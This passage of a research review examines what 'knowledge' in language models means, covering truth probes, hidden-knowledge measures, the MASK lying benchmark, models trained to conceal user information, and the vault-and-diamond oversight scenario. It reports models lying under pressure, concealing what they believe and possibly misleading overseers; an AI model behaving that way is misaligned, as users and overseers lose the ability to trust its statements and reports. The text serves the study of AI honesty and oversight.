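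The researchers give the network each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and record its internal activity. A probe turns this activity into two probabilities: p⁺, that the "yes" version is true, and p⁻, that the "no" version is. Training the probe minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the total is 0.25.

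Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA may have known answers it did not give, but a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the added text may have been unfamiliar to the model. They did not test the method on models that were lying.

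*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the formula does not single out knowledge. The questions can be divided into two groups in any way, for example by whether they contain the letter "k". A probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other, gets a perfect score of zero.

The same thing happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, many probes sorted the reviews by that word rather than by whether they were positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. Their general point doesn't depend on this case, because a character's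 beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

Training a probe on correct answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the probe learns what people take to be true, which may differ from what the model takes to be true. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that nobody has a well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

### Answers that a model never gives

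An answer key does help with a narrower question, which is whether a model contains correct information that it fails to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted a definition of knowledge that a computer could apply. For each question, they take a list of plausible answers and a method of scoring them, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

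If K is 1 for every wording of the question, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact by that scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods can also use activity inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one.

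One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs.

| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
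| Probe of internal activity | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Gekhman and colleagues tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

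The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned these answers in training. Its examples of correct answers were ones the model had given under greedy decoding, so it might have learned to recognise answers that come easily to the model. But that cannot explain why it favoured answers the model never gave.

It is less clear that the model *knows* these answers. The definition requires K to hold up across different wordings of a question, which is close to a test of safety, but the experiment used only one wording per question to save computation and did not check related facts. Even minimal accounts of knowledge also require that the information be available to guide what the model does, and it is not if only the researchers' probe can use it.

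Other researchers set the bar elsewhere. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model has latent knowledge of a biomedical term's identifier if at least one of 50 random samples is correct. Long codes are hard to guess, but the same rule would be too lenient for birthdays. A model that picked dates at random would pass for

1 − (364/365)⁵⁰ ≈ 13%

of people. The answers that Gekhman's models never produced in 1,000 attempts would fail this test, although the probe ranked them first.

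Several papers from 2026 suggest that models often fail to state facts because they cannot recall them, rather than because they are hiding them. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests this by supplying only the first token of the right answer and comparing the result with that of equally probable wrong first tokens. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning can turn a model's rare correct answers into reliable ones without adding new facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that writing out reasoning lets models reach answers they otherwise almost never could, partly because recalling related facts helps. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent latent knowledge may be recall that works in some contexts and not in others.

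### Measuring honesty against belief

A model that cannot recall a fact is not being dishonest, so to find dishonesty, researchers have to compare what a model says with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison, although the "K" in its name stands for "Knowledge". It defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent of getting someone to accept the statement. It separately measures whether the belief is true, and calls this accuracy.

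For each of 1,500 examples, the researchers first give the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. They then ask about the same matter neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and do not count a lie. Among the ten models for which they list exact rates, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, but the results show that a model can be more accurate without being more honest.

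When Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, its replies agreed with their verdicts 83.6% of the time. But a model that is playing a role may not be asserting anything, and the researchers build the intent to mislead into their scenarios without separately checking that the model has it. Their measure of belief also depends on what the model says when nobody is pressing it to lie, so a model that lied consistently even then would be counted as honest.

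More recent work also defines lying by belief, even when it uses the word "knowing". *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect "knowing falsehoods", which it defines as statements the model believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares a model's statements with its "default belief", which is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The paper discards questions where the default belief is wrong, to test whether detectors can recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. But belief and truth always agree on the remaining questions, so a detector that tracked truth would do as well as one that tracked belief.

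Some researchers study concealment directly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to reveal it was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that give false answers on censored topics, and finds that they can accurately classify their own false answers as false.

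All this work assumes that models have something like beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. For the most capable models, a single number for the strength of a belief was enough to reconstruct with high accuracy the responses to 16 prompts about the same case. Attributing beliefs to these models is therefore useful for predicting their behaviour, whether or not they have beliefs in the thick sense.

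### Four combinations of belief and assertion

Suppose a user asks a model whether the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama or Tokyo. The model may have a true or false belief, and it may answer sincerely or not.

| The model believes | It answers | Is the answer true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okayama | "Okayama" (sincere) | Yes | Honest and correct |
| Okayama | "Tokyo" (insincere) | No | A lie that is false |
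| Tokyo | "Tokyo" (sincere) | No | An honest mistake |
| Tokyo | "Okayama" (insincere) | Yes | A lie that happens to be true |

The last row follows from defining a lie as an assertion that contradicts the speaker's belief. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the instructions for an AI judge state that a true statement can be a lie. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) likewise uses separate terms for a speaker's honesty, which depends on their beliefs, and for the truth of what they say.

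Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Okayama". A perfect lie detector would flag a model that believes "Okayama" but says "Tokyo", and also one that believes "Tokyo" but says "Okayama". If an overseer elicited each model's belief and used it in place of the answer, the first answer would be corrected, but the second would change from true to false.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out the relevant conditions in logic:

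- **Truthful:** if a system states S, then S is true.
- **Undeluded:** if it believes S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if it states S, then it believes S.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system can be mistaken.

Evans and colleagues prefer rules that require truthfulness to rules that require only honesty, partly because it is unclear what beliefs a system has. Another reason is what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system for stating a useful falsehood but punishes it for saying what it doesn't believe, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. They also compare a complex AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know is false.

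For these reasons, they define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth. By this definition, the true answer in the last row is not a lie. Since no system can avoid every mistake, they propose a standard that prohibits "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

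### Why researchers say "know"

The comparison with databases explains some of this vocabulary, because Gekhman and colleagues, like Petroni and colleagues, took their facts from a knowledge base. But it does not explain the vocabulary used for the vault, where there is no stored entry to compare with the predictor's view.

"Know" may also seem to avoid the dispute over whether models believe anything. Farquhar and colleagues set that dispute aside and use "knowledge" as shorthand for information about the world in a model's weights. They care that something in the weights causes consistently successful predictions. The shorthand works as long as nobody takes it to mean knowledge in the ordinary sense, which most philosophers think requires belief.

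A better reason is that the word "know" separates ignorance from concealment. If a model says that the diamond is safe when it isn't, its developers need to find out whether it was mistaken or misleading them, because the remedies differ. Saying that the model knew the diamond wasn't safe rules out a mistake, but so does saying that it had a true belief. A model that hid a belief that was true only by luck would still be concealing the truth.

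Factivity is what belief cannot supply. If the predictor knows that someone has tampered with the camera, then someone has. If it merely believes this, the overseer also has to ask how often such beliefs are true. However, no way of reading a model's internal activity can guarantee the truth of what it finds. Suppose a share r of a model's beliefs on yes-or-no questions is true, and a reporter states the model's belief correctly with probability f. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that a report is true is

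rf + (1 − r)(1 − f).

If r is 0.90 and f is 0.95, this is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A perfect reporter would raise it only to 0.90, the reliability of the beliefs.

### Which projects need knowledge

Detecting a model's lies requires only that the model have beliefs, not knowledge. A detector that flagged only false statements would miss lies that happen to be true, and it might mistake honest errors for lies. Rules like those of Evans and colleagues don't require the system to have either beliefs or knowledge, since they depend on whether a statement is true and on what a comparable system could have recognised.

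Research on facts that models fail to state requires the model's information to be true, which researchers can check against an answer key. They can call this information knowledge if they say how they measure it, but their results do not depend on whether the model meets any further condition for knowledge.

The vault example comes closest to requiring knowledge, because the overseer has no independent way to check the reporter's answers. A lucky true belief about the camera would protect the diamond once, but it would give the overseer no reason to trust the next report. The predictor's beliefs must be reliably true in the scenes that people cannot judge, and the reporter must state them. It would also help if the reporter could indicate which beliefs were likely to be wrong. The diamond's presence does not depend on whether the predictor has goals of its own or deserves credit for being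 right.
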